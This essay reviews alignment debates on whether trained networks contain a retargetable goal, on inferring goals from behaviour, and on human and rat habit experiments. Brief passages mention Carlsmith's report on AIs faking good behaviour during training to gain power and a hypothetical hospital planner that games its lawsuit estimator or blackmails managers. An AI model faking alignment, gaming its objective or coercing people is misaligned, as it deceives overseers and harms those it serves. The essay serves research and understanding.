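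Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. The most important is that the situations have nothing in common. In chess, by contrast, a rule like "put rooks on open files" helps in millions of positions, so training can build in many such rules without dividing its budget by the number of positions.

They also list pressures against learned search. Training that penalizes running time should favour heuristics worked out in advance over search. They conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Gradient descent might also fail to reach a search algorithm that would perform well, because it moves in small steps and a half-built search may be useless.

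The compression argument is at most a reason to expect search. It does not show that the goal will be a replaceable input, since a network could solve every maze with "head for the exit" built into each step.

### Dropping constraints to find heuristics

Wentworth gave a reason to expect replaceable goals in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). By "search" he means any process that takes in a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that scores well on it. He wrote the piece as a follow-up because many readers had thought he meant a process that generates complete plans and discards the bad ones, which is far too slow for most problems.

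People plan a trip to the grocery store in stages, rather than by comparing thousands of complete trips. Someone with a full calendar might look for a free hour first, since that rules out most of the possibilities, and then pick a shop near wherever they will be. They might then remember the frozen food and move the trip to the end of the day, when they will be going straight home. At each stage they solve an easier problem that leaves out most of the constraints, then use the answer to guide them on the harder one. Computer scientists call this *relaxation*. It is a general way of producing heuristics, so an agent that can do it does not need to learn a new set for every goal.

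In a maze, the walls are the constraint to drop. Without them, the shortest path is a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. The A* algorithm, a standard method for finding routes, can use this length to estimate the distance remaining from each place it could explore. It adds the estimate to the distance travelled to reach that place, and explores the place with the lowest total first. Walls can only make a journey longer, so the straight-line estimate is never too high. This guarantees that the first complete route A* selects is a shortest one.

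Suppose the courier is in room 4 of the 100-room building, with doors to rooms 3 and 14, and wants to reach room 57. Rooms are numbered along each row, so room 57 is four rows and three columns from room 14, a straight-line distance of 5. From room 3 it is five rows and four columns away, or about 6.4. Each room is one step from the start, so the totals are 6 and 7.4, and A* explores from room 14 first. If the goal changes to room 12, A* doesn't need to be taught a new heuristic. The same formula gives remaining distances of 2 from room 14 and about 1.4 from room 3, so A* explores from room 3 first.

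Wentworth thinks this is typical, and that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. The most important constraints in an environment, such as a lack of time or money, affect nearly everything one might try to do there. Someone with little free time benefits from picking a time slot first, whether planning a holiday, a workout or a meeting. Stored solutions to common subproblems can also speed up planning for many goals.

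He expects the goal to be replaceable because search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and from Sacramento to Seattle. Each of these is a new search with a new goal. A network that breaks problems down this way needs a search procedure that accepts different goals, even if its training rewarded only one. One general procedure is also more compact than a separate one for each subproblem.

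### The outermost call

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that the systems we should worry about will contain a retargetable search. He considers this a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with only weak arguments in its favour. He also pointed out that search takes a lot of computation. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on which plans it comes up with. Suppose the courier always thinks of ten routes that all end near room 57, because room 57 was its goal when it learned to propose routes. If an editor changes only the final comparison, so that it favours room 12, the courier will choose the best of those ten routes for reaching room 12 and still end up near room 57.

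Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be imagining brute-force search, and that relaxation can produce the heuristics a better search needs. Shah answered that an editor would have to change the heuristics as well as the goal, because heuristics are specific to both the setting and the goal, and would presumably become more specific as systems became more powerful. Wentworth disagreed, again using straight-line distance as his example.

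Shah and Wentworth turned out to have different systems in mind. Shah had been thinking of an AI that consists entirely of one big search for one fixed goal. He saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't fill such a system with heuristics that serve only that goal. Wentworth was thinking of an AI that repeatedly calls search as a subroutine, with different subgoals. Shah asked what the editor would change in that case. Some part of the system selects the subgoals passed to the search. If the editor could replace that part with a fixed concept without crippling the AI, Shah asked, why hadn't gradient descent already done so, with "reward" as the concept?

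Wentworth answered that the editor should redirect only the outermost call. To deliver a parcel to room 57, the courier may have to get through a locked door, which may require finding a key. These inner searches should continue as before, each with its own subgoal. Only the delivery to room 57 needs a new target, because it serves no larger search.

Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly be built like this, and said he had no very strong reason to think the edit would fail on such a system. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role. Wentworth's answer gives some reason to expect an outermost call, because recursion is useful, but he did not point to a trained network that has one.

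Shah also prefers safety methods that remain useful when interpretability tools are poor. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One system could point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody understands the rest of the opponent's mechanism. Retargeting cannot use such partial information.

### Short programs and fixed budgets

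Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, criticized the compression argument. Human programmers like short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and the shortest program for a task is often some kind of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow for all but the shortest lists.

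Gradient descent, by contrast, trains a network with fixed limits on computation and memory. The network might have 50 steps to compute its answer, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training favours the weights that perform best within these limits, and a search would use computation that could instead run a better policy. Vendrov therefore expects something more like a loose bundle of heuristics. The disagreement is largely about whether training favours short descriptions or efficient use of a fixed-size circuit. These two criteria can favour very different policies, as in Merlin's problem.

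Vendrov allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes offer few regularities to exploit, so an agent that learns to solve them may well learn to search. Evolution may also have favoured search more than gradient descent does, because a limited amount of DNA had to specify the brain.

Wentworth argues in defence that training favours compact policies even when it isn't designed to. When a policy needs only some of a network's weights, the others can take any value. A larger share of the possible weight settings then gives that policy, so training is more likely to produce it.

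In the comments on *What's General-Purpose Search*, Vendrov objected that training usually includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and so favours networks whose squared weights have a small sum. Small weights are not the same as a short program. He also proposed a test using the language model GPT-3. If most of its weights were free to vary, it should be possible to train a copy with ten to a hundred times fewer. He wrote that in practice, performance fell dramatically after about a twofold reduction. Far smaller language models have since outperformed GPT-3, which weakens this evidence, although they learned their own policies instead of copying GPT-3's.

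Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that being able to vary half the weights would already be a great deal of freedom. He added that the free directions might be combinations of many weights, in which case nobody could simply delete the spare weights. He then suggested that small weights and short descriptions might be related after all. Around each good setting of the weights there is a region where the *loss*, the error that training is meant to reduce, stays low. According to calculations Bushnaq had not yet published, this region is broader and flatter when the network computes fewer independent features. Penalizing large weights might limit how much information passes between parts of the network, and so lead to fewer features and flatter regions.

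Vendrov said this would matter a lot to his view if it held up. Bushnaq himself wasn't sure that the number of independent features corresponds to Kolmogorov complexity. Even if it does, one would still have to show that a search needs fewer features than a good set of heuristics for the same task.

The dispute was partly about what "search" means. Vendrov had used the word for processes that evaluate many candidates, and he calls human problem-solving "not very search-like" because people directly consider only a few dozen possibilities. By Wentworth's definition, people are good at search. After reading about relaxation, Vendrov became much more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks.

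He accepted the argument from recursion only for recurrent networks, which can apply the same weights repeatedly to their own intermediate results. *Searching for Search* (2022) explains that a transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, each with its own weights, so it has to learn a subroutine twice to use it at two stages of a single pass. Recursion therefore loses much of its advantage in compactness. The difficulty is smaller for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because it applies the same weights again for every word.

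### Redirecting a chess program

Mark Xu, also commenting on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, argued that the best algorithms for a given goal and computing budget are basically never retargetable. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, combines a search with specialized heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. Only the search could serve another goal. Xu's example of another goal was to maximize the largest number of pawns Stockfish ever has. A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, so that goal is already met when the game begins, but keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40 would make the same point.

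Giveaway chess shows which parts of such a program depend on the goal. The pieces move almost as usual, but captures are compulsory and players win by losing all their pieces. The code that lists the legal moves would need only small changes, and the program could still save time by skipping lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow. But its evaluation of positions would be worse than useless, because it would score an extra queen as a great advantage. With a new winning condition and the old evaluation, the program would play sensibly only when the end of the game was close enough for its search to reach.

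Xu added that the endgame tables would also be useless for a new goal, so someone would have to compute them again. Changing one line of Muller's small table generator gives it a new goal, but the generator must then recompute the whole table.

Straight-line distance and Stockfish's heuristics both estimate how promising a situation is without exploring it fully. Straight-line distance takes the goal as an input, whereas Stockfish's heuristics have the goal of winning built in, because they approximate a value function, which is always defined for a particular goal. Which kind a network learns probably depends on its training. Heuristics that accept a destination would be useful to a courier trained on deliveries to every room in a building, but a program trained only to win at chess would have no use for heuristics that accept different goals, except perhaps for its subgoals.

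Another commenter replied to Xu that training on varied data produces general techniques, and an AI without them wouldn't count as generally intelligent. Someone else granted that specialized AIs may be more efficient but thought that general ones would pose most of the danger. Xu answered that even general minds are much better at some things than at others. People could devote their lives to building large cubes of iron, for example, but they are far better at pursuing status. He therefore expected that an AI redirected towards human values would pursue them much less skilfully than its original goal, and might lose out to unedited AIs. The first of these commenters thought that developers could probably redirect all the relevant systems, which would then serve human values "inefficiently but well enough to save the day".

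Another reply was that the proposal would be useful even without its last step. If developers could read the goal of a search, they could stop training a system that had the wrong one, adjust the training and start again. Specialized heuristics would not prevent this, as long as the goal was still written somewhere developers could read it.

### Clean and messy goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers useful terms for this last condition in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023). It is a section of *Scheming AIs*, his report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. A cleanly goal-directed system divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its world model and its ability to reason about means and ends. In a messy one, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different circumstances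 trigger. This makes it hard to tell final goals from subgoals, or either from beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction, and regards it as a matter of degree.

Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do almost any task they hear described, often at the first attempt, so they must have some general ability to reason about how to achieve a goal. But much of their behaviour is closer to habit. Someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and an experienced bond trader relies on instincts that would fail in another market. He expects bounded minds in a limited range of environments, including AIs somewhat more capable than humans, to keep many such shortcuts.

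Carlsmith gives the example of two equally intelligent and fit people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. Fred will probably do the job better, because horror and pity will distract Bob, however hard he tries. Bob's compassion affects what he wants, what he notices and how firmly he handles the animals, so turning him into Fred would require changing much more than a goal slot. For the same reason, Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could give a messy system a new goal with a tiny adjustment and have its old abilities immediately serve that goal.

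In a clean system, by contrast, a goal may take very few bits to specify once the world model exists. If the system already has a million concepts, picking out one of them takes 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. A long description of "what the user intends" would then count as part of the world model, and the goal would only point to it. This makes the edit Wentworth wants look small, but a bad goal would take just as few bits to specify. A preference for short descriptions would do little to steer training towards "what the user intends" and away from "what the user will reward". Both results depend on how one measures simplicity, and Carlsmith complains in *Simplicity arguments*, another section of the report, that discussions of the topic are often too vague about this.

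Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by probing a system's internal states. If they are right, there may be no fact about which part of a network is its goal. Wentworth's proposal could still work in practice, because researchers can check what an edit does. If changing one small part of a network reliably makes it pursue a different outcome just as skilfully, that part is worth calling a goal slot. Researchers have tried such edits on a small network that solves mazes.

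### The debate since 2025

Wentworth still held to the strategy at the end of 2025. *The Plan* again ends with the step "Retarget the Search", though he describes this as the middle of a range of possible plans. He works on natural abstraction because he thinks most otherwise promising plans get stuck there. He reports some mathematical progress on identifying which information about a physical system remains useful at a distance. How a network represents that information is still a "wide open" question, so the first step of the original proposal cannot yet be carried out.

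One commenter on the update doubted that an AI would contain the right concepts. Concepts like love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind, and an AI might have no natural use for them. It is also hard to predict how people's values would develop if they knew more and thought longer, so an AI would need an indirect description of those values as its target. The commenter could not see how to point a search at such a description.

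Another commenter called the idea of retargeting a mind to human values "nonsensical", arguing that a mind's values are spread messily across all of it, so giving it precise new ones would be about as hard as writing a new mind from scratch. A third commenter defended the proposal, arguing that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had a quite different goal, and the plans they come up with are not much worse than their plans for their real goals. The commenter concluded that people's ability to plan must be easy to redirect, at least briefly, and that an edit that started this process and kept it from stopping would already redirect a great deal of planning power.

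The sceptic agreed that, after perhaps a century of research, someone might be able to edit a person to work on a given mathematics problem for ten minutes, but doubted that this would work for much longer periods. Suppose a clever person is going to spend 50 years alone on an island with everything they need, and a small edit at the start is meant to make them devote much of that time to one hard problem in number theory. Sooner or later they will ask themselves why they are working on it. An editor might try to remove their ability to ask this, but solving a hard problem requires a mind that keeps asking which questions are worth pursuing.

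The editor could instead plant false memories of a promised reward. But anyone who could make such a promise convincing could probably make a real one without editing the person's brain. The editor could also strengthen an interest the person already has, which might work on a mathematician already drawn to the problem but not on someone who has never heard of the objects it describes. After a few hours of looking for a better method, the sceptic had become somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided the editor would accept about a tenth of the person's full effort.

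## Human behaviour and the many goals that fit it

The argument over whether an editor could redirect a person's planning relied on the assumption that people have goals and that others can roughly tell what they are. People constantly judge each other's goals, mostly from what others do and say. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to automate this by inferring a reward function that explains a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which reward function is right, even if the observer knows everything the person would ever do. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

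### Compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy, including any mistakes the person makes in pursuing it. The pair is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows π completely and knows how the environment works, so watching the person would teach them nothing more.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, changes neither the best behaviour nor the person's ranking of outcomes, so this ambiguity is harmless. A single environment may not reveal some preferences, but watching an optimal agent in enough different environments does.

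People are not optimal agents. Once the planner may contain mistakes, every reward function is compatible with every policy π, because the planner could be one that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

This matters for an AI that tries to help someone by maximizing their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the AI's failure by its *regret*, the difference between the highest total reward it could have achieved and the total it does achieve. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the AI does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

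The usual remedy for this kind of problem is Occam's razor. The observer would favour the compatible pair with the shortest description.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy and reveal nothing about what the person wants:

- The *indifferent planner* ignores its reward function and always returns π. Its partner is a reward function that gives zero to everything.
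- The *greedy planner* picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is the copied-out goal, which gives one point to whatever π does.
- The *anti-greedy planner* picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner takes away one point for whatever action π takes and gives zero to any other.

Suppose Ann drinks coffee when she is tired and water when she is rested. She says she is trying to give up coffee but can't resist it when tired. The table shows five pairs that all produce this behaviour: her account, the three degenerate pairs, and a pair that reverses the signs in her account.

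| Account | Planner | Coffee when tired | Water when tired | Coffee when rested | Water when rested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Coffee when tired, water when rested, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Ann's own | Coffee when tired, whatever the rewards; otherwise highest reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
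| Ann's own, negated | Coffee when tired, whatever the rewards; otherwise lowest reward | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The greedy account is sensible here, since many people like coffee only when they are tired. It becomes strange when applied to a whole life, because it treats every typo and missed train as something the person wanted.

An AI that tried to maximize Ann's reward would act very differently depending on which account of that reward it believed. It would lock the coffee away if it believed her own account, and serve her coffee all day if it believed the negated one. Under the anti-greedy account, it would bring her water when she was tired and coffee when she was rested. Under the indifferent account, it would have no reason to do anything.

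*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts inferring people's goals from their behaviour with physics. Suppose someone proposes that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour general relativity over this theory, but engineers could use either, because they only need the predictions. Two accounts of a person's goals can also make all the same predictions, but an AI that serves that person has to choose between them.

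### Why these pairs are so short

The proof that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as possible has two steps. First, as in the description-length inequality, a program for any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy with one added instruction:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

where a is the length of that instruction. Second, a program for the policy can be turned into any of the degenerate pairs by adding a few fixed instructions. For the greedy pair, these are to give one point to the action that the program outputs and none to the others, and to pick the action with the most points. If b is the length of these additions, then

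K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest. In an ordinary programming language, a and b take only a few lines of code, however long the policy is. The result holds only for "reasonable" languages, in which such operations are short.

A similar argument applies to negation. Given any compatible pair of planner and reward function, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs again before it does anything else. The behaviour stays the same and the length of the description changes by at most a constant, so we can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

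Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the indifferent planner never uses its reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy itself. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally long. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one can get around this requirement by dividing the possible situations into two sets and using the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other.

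### Whether the true pair could still be the shortest

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not whether the person's real planner and reward function are even closer. A difference of a few lines of code can matter because the standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so a pair that is 30 bits longer starts out about a billion times less probable. A conference reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann asked for upper bounds on the constant in the proof for this kind of reason.

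Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair is much longer than the minimum, but they offer only informal arguments for this. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about when people are being irrational. Such a pair has to specify how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must separate this effect from how much the buyer likes the product, for every buyer and every product.

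They also argue that the policy doesn't determine where to draw this line. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in standard puzzles about gambling, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for extracting preferences from behaviour without finding one.

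This evidence shows that people use more than the observed behaviour in their judgements, but it is less informative about description length. If the shortest program for Ann's behaviour consists of a planner and a goal, then the pair is barely longer to describe than the policy, because the only addition is a marker for where the goal ends and the planner begins. If the shortest program is a tangle of habits and impulses, as Carlsmith's messy picture suggests, then dividing it into a planner and a goal takes many choices, each of which adds length. Whether Occam's razor can find a person's goal therefore depends partly on whether the mechanism behind their behaviour divides into a planner and a goal.

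Even when an agent's behaviour separates cleanly into a goal and a planner, the pair with both negated is almost as short to describe as the true pair. The shortest account of the behaviour therefore need not contain the agent's goal, even if we know the whole policy.

### Adding assumptions about people

People can usually agree that someone who missed their train did not want to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that nobody could have derived from observed behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. One reply to the theorem is to build such assumptions into the algorithm.

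The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to them. This excludes the anti-greedy planner and allows for occasional mistakes, but it assumes that mistakes are random. If Ann gives in every time she is tired, the algorithm will treat this as strong evidence that she wants the coffee. The problem also affects training AI systems on human feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026) that such training always involves some assumption about how people form the preferences they express, and that a poor assumption may lead the system to learn the wrong reward.

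*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how a few assumptions might be enough. Researchers could label some examples for the algorithm, such as by marking a case of the social-security-number effect as a bias. In the optimistic scenario, the algorithm learns roughly what a preference is from these labels. It can then interpret everything people have written on the subject, including novels and psychology papers, and use it to refine what it has learned.

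In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. The brain reuses its parts for different purposes. For example, the moral preference for purity draws on the emotion of disgust. So some biases may resemble preferences more closely than they resemble other biases. The algorithm would make large errors on anything beyond the labelled examples, and reading more wouldn't help, because it would treat a psychology paper as more behaviour to predict. Armstrong stresses that greater intelligence would not solve this, because the problem is with the categories.

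A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Ann drinks the coffee but would approve of a friend who hid it. If her preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. The method assumes that preferences differ less than biases do between acting and approving. Researchers would still have to decide whether people are more biased when they act or when they approve.

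### Looking at the mechanism

The other reply is to examine how the person produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a third king and a pair of tens, so only an opponent with the other two tens can beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands.

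She might want to win the money, or she might be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing. In the first case, her algorithm could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. In the second, it could estimate her chance of winning from Bob's confident manner and call if it is below one half. Both algorithms call on this hand, but anyone who could read the code would see the difference.

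Other hands, such as one where Alice knew Bob's cards, would also distinguish these two algorithms. But drawing a conclusion from those hands also requires assumptions, such as that Alice isn't trying to lose and failing. Reading the code avoids some of these assumptions but introduces others. The reader has to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and the variables in a brain have no labels. This approach also assumes that some part of the mechanism works like a goal.

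### Rats that stop pressing a lever

Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to test whether an animal acts from a goal. The experimenter makes a reward worthless and sees whether the animal stops the action that earned it. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, credit the standard version to Adams and Dickinson, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets.

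In their 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson also gave the rats a second food regardless of what the rats did. Then, away from the lever, they put each rat off one of the two foods by making the rat ill. When the rats returned to the lever, those put off the food they used to earn pressed significantly less than those put off the free food.

All the rats had been ill, so general queasiness does not explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that the lever now led to something nasty, because the experimenters delivered no food then. To press less, a rat had to combine its knowledge that the lever produced these pellets with its new dislike of them.

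After much longer training, rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Researchers call such behaviour a *habit*, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the response without any thought of the food. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that not every laboratory has reproduced this effect of long training.

Damage to different parts of the rat brain affects the two kinds of control separately. According to *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, still respond to changes in the food's value after long training. Rats with damage to the inner part form habits unusually early. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* reports a similar contrast between two areas of the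 frontal cortex. Damage to the prelimbic cortex makes rats insensitive to a goal's value even after brief training, while damage to the infralimbic cortex makes them more sensitive.

### People and snacks

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) adapted the test for people. Their 31 participants saw abstract images on a screen and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the keys, which no longer earned anything. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it, much like the rats.

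When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, this was the only experiment to have shown that long training produces habits in people. They report five attempts of their own, and the last two closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
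| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per image | 160 trials per image | Some coins now cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

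In the coin experiment, the same people learned some images briefly and others at length. The other experiments compared separate groups.

None of the five experiments showed a significant overall effect of training on how people responded to the loss of value. In the shock experiment, pedal presses fell by an average of 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials seemed slightly less flexible than those with 4, but people with 96 did not. In the first snack experiment, the one-day group slowed by 0.24 presses a second for the unwanted snack and the three-day group by 0.40, the opposite of what habit formation would produce.

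These results don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, so three days may be far too short. People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* supports this. After long practice, people were biased towards the practised behaviour when they responded within about a second, but the bias largely disappeared when they took two and a half to three seconds. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports producing habits through training, and attributes earlier failures partly to fitting the practice into too short a period.

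### A habit or another goal

In the snack experiments, people in both groups still pressed quite often for food they had already eaten their fill of. Two later teams, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, also found that longer training had no effect, but most of their participants had hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill. Both teams concluded that a single day of training had been enough to form habits.

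*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many of these people were still pursuing a goal. They may have wanted to save the snack for later or to do well in the experiment, or they may just have been bored. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this ambiguity. The same behaviour fits a person who doesn't want any more food but whose planner ignores its value, and a person who does want more and has a competent planner.

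Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of snacks to reduce the appeal of such other goals. Their 107 participants earned gold bars and diamonds, both worth money, and then learned that one of the two would now cost them money. Training for three days instead of one again made no significant difference to their response. Statistical analysis divided the participants into 71 who changed their behaviour a great deal and 36 who changed it less, though most of the 36 still changed it somewhat.

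Those 36 also rated the devalued item as more pleasant than the others did. Across all participants, the item's loss of appeal had a correlation of 0.32 with the change in behaviour, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 in the two earlier teams' data. These correlations are modest, so some of the persistent pressing may still have been habit. The comparison also relies on the normative assumption that people's ratings reflect what they want.

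### What devaluation can establish

No result of a devaluation test could refute the theorem, because what the rat does in the test is part of its policy. The greedy account's reward function assigns a point for not pressing after the illness if the rat stops, and a point for pressing if it continues. The account fits perfectly in both cases because its reward function is a copy of the behaviour.

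But someone can write down this reward function only after seeing the result. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows the whole policy, whereas the experimenters had seen only the training and wanted to know what the rat would do next. Two hypotheses about the rat's mechanism predicted different behaviour. If past rewards had only strengthened a link between the lever and the response, an illness suffered elsewhere would not change that link, and the rat would keep pressing. If the rat instead took the food's current value into account, it would press less.

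The result is therefore evidence about what information the mechanism uses. The brain damage studies are more informative because they change the mechanism and not just the situation. They suggest that sensitivity to value depends on particular tissue, and that an animal can lose this sensitivity and still press levers. This is some evidence that a brain has separable parts, but the separation is between two ways of controlling behaviour. The studies do not show that either one contains a slot where an experimenter could write in a new goal.

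Interpreting such tests also requires assuming that a sick rat stops wanting the pellets, but that is far easier to accept than a complete theory of what rats want. Nobody can run an equivalent test for most human goals, because it's unclear how to make friendship or fairness temporarily worthless to someone.

### How long human values are

Even a perfect method for inferring a person's goal might return something very long. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) among several works that argue directly for the complexity of human values. On this view, no short formula captures everything people care about. For example, drugging everyone would satisfy the short goal "make people happy". Adding that people should also be free and know the truth rules out the drugs, but the statement then grows longer because it must also specify how much happiness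 to give up for how much truth.

People can tell each other what they want in a few words. Armstrong suggests this is because they interpret others partly through empathy, by projecting their own preferences onto them. A short request works because the listener already has most of the information. Writing out the same information for a system without a human brain might take a great deal of space.

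If human values take a long description, an AI that had copied them would have a goal too long for an overseer to read in full. That goal could still be much shorter to describe than the AI's behaviour. An AI with different values might have a very short goal, so we can't infer the length of its goal from the length of human values.

As Carlsmith noted, an AI could also have a short goal that points to a concept that takes much longer to describe, such as "what the user intends". But an AI that learned about people by predicting their behaviour might have formed several related concepts, including what people choose when they are tired and what they say they want. Armstrong expects the variables that emerge naturally from behaviour to mix preferences, beliefs and biases. An overseer who found the pointer would still have to work out which concept it pointed to.

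## Maze-solving networks that pursue several goals

An overseer who searches a trained agent for its goal assumes it has a single goal. *Shard theory*, developed by the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, holds that training usually produces many drives instead. Each drive, or shard, becomes active in situations like those in which the agent earned reward. Suppose a courier robot learned its job in a building where nearly all the parcels went to the top row of rooms. It might have learned one drive to go to the address on the parcel and another to go to the top row, and the two would conflict when a parcel was addressed to the bottom row.

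In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for shards in a small network. In the discussion below the report, a team member lists the theory's predictions. An observer who knows what the agent was rewarded for in similar situations should be able to predict which drive will win. Each drive should also consist of smaller circuits that researchers can alter separately.

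If this is right, a description of an agent's goals has to list several drives and the conditions that trigger them. The list would be longer than "room 57" but could still be far shorter than the policy. However, Wentworth's proposal to redirect a network's search requires a single place to write in a new goal, and there might not be one.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

A more sceptical view is that an AI has no underlying goal, only heuristics that different contexts trigger, and that people may describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call this view *goal reductionism*. They call the opposite view, that goals explain the rest of an AI's behaviour, *goal realism*. Their main target is the argument that AIs will probably learn to fake good behaviour because so many possible goals would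 lead them to do so. Belrose later said that the attack on goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accept some version of that argument.

One of their reasons is that a separate goal slot is inefficient. A planner that can serve any goal gives up specialised shortcuts, as Xu had argued, and also has to keep information that is useless for its present goal. They add that networks trained as a whole for one task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

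Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate plans for an operation. A second network estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system compares only a few plans, the result depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose, but if it compares an enormous number, it will find plans that exploit errors in the estimate, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery would also prevent lawsuits, but they see no reason why such a plan would get the lowest estimate.

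One commenter on the essay objected that a goal can be the better description, since "it is trying to win" is far shorter than a table of a chess program's moves. Belrose and Pope can accept this, since they allow that a goal may compactly explain behaviour. But they deny that the goal comes first and the behaviour follows from it. Another commenter pointed out that at least some people seem to have internal goals. A reductionist can also reduce goals to internal machinery instead of behaviour.

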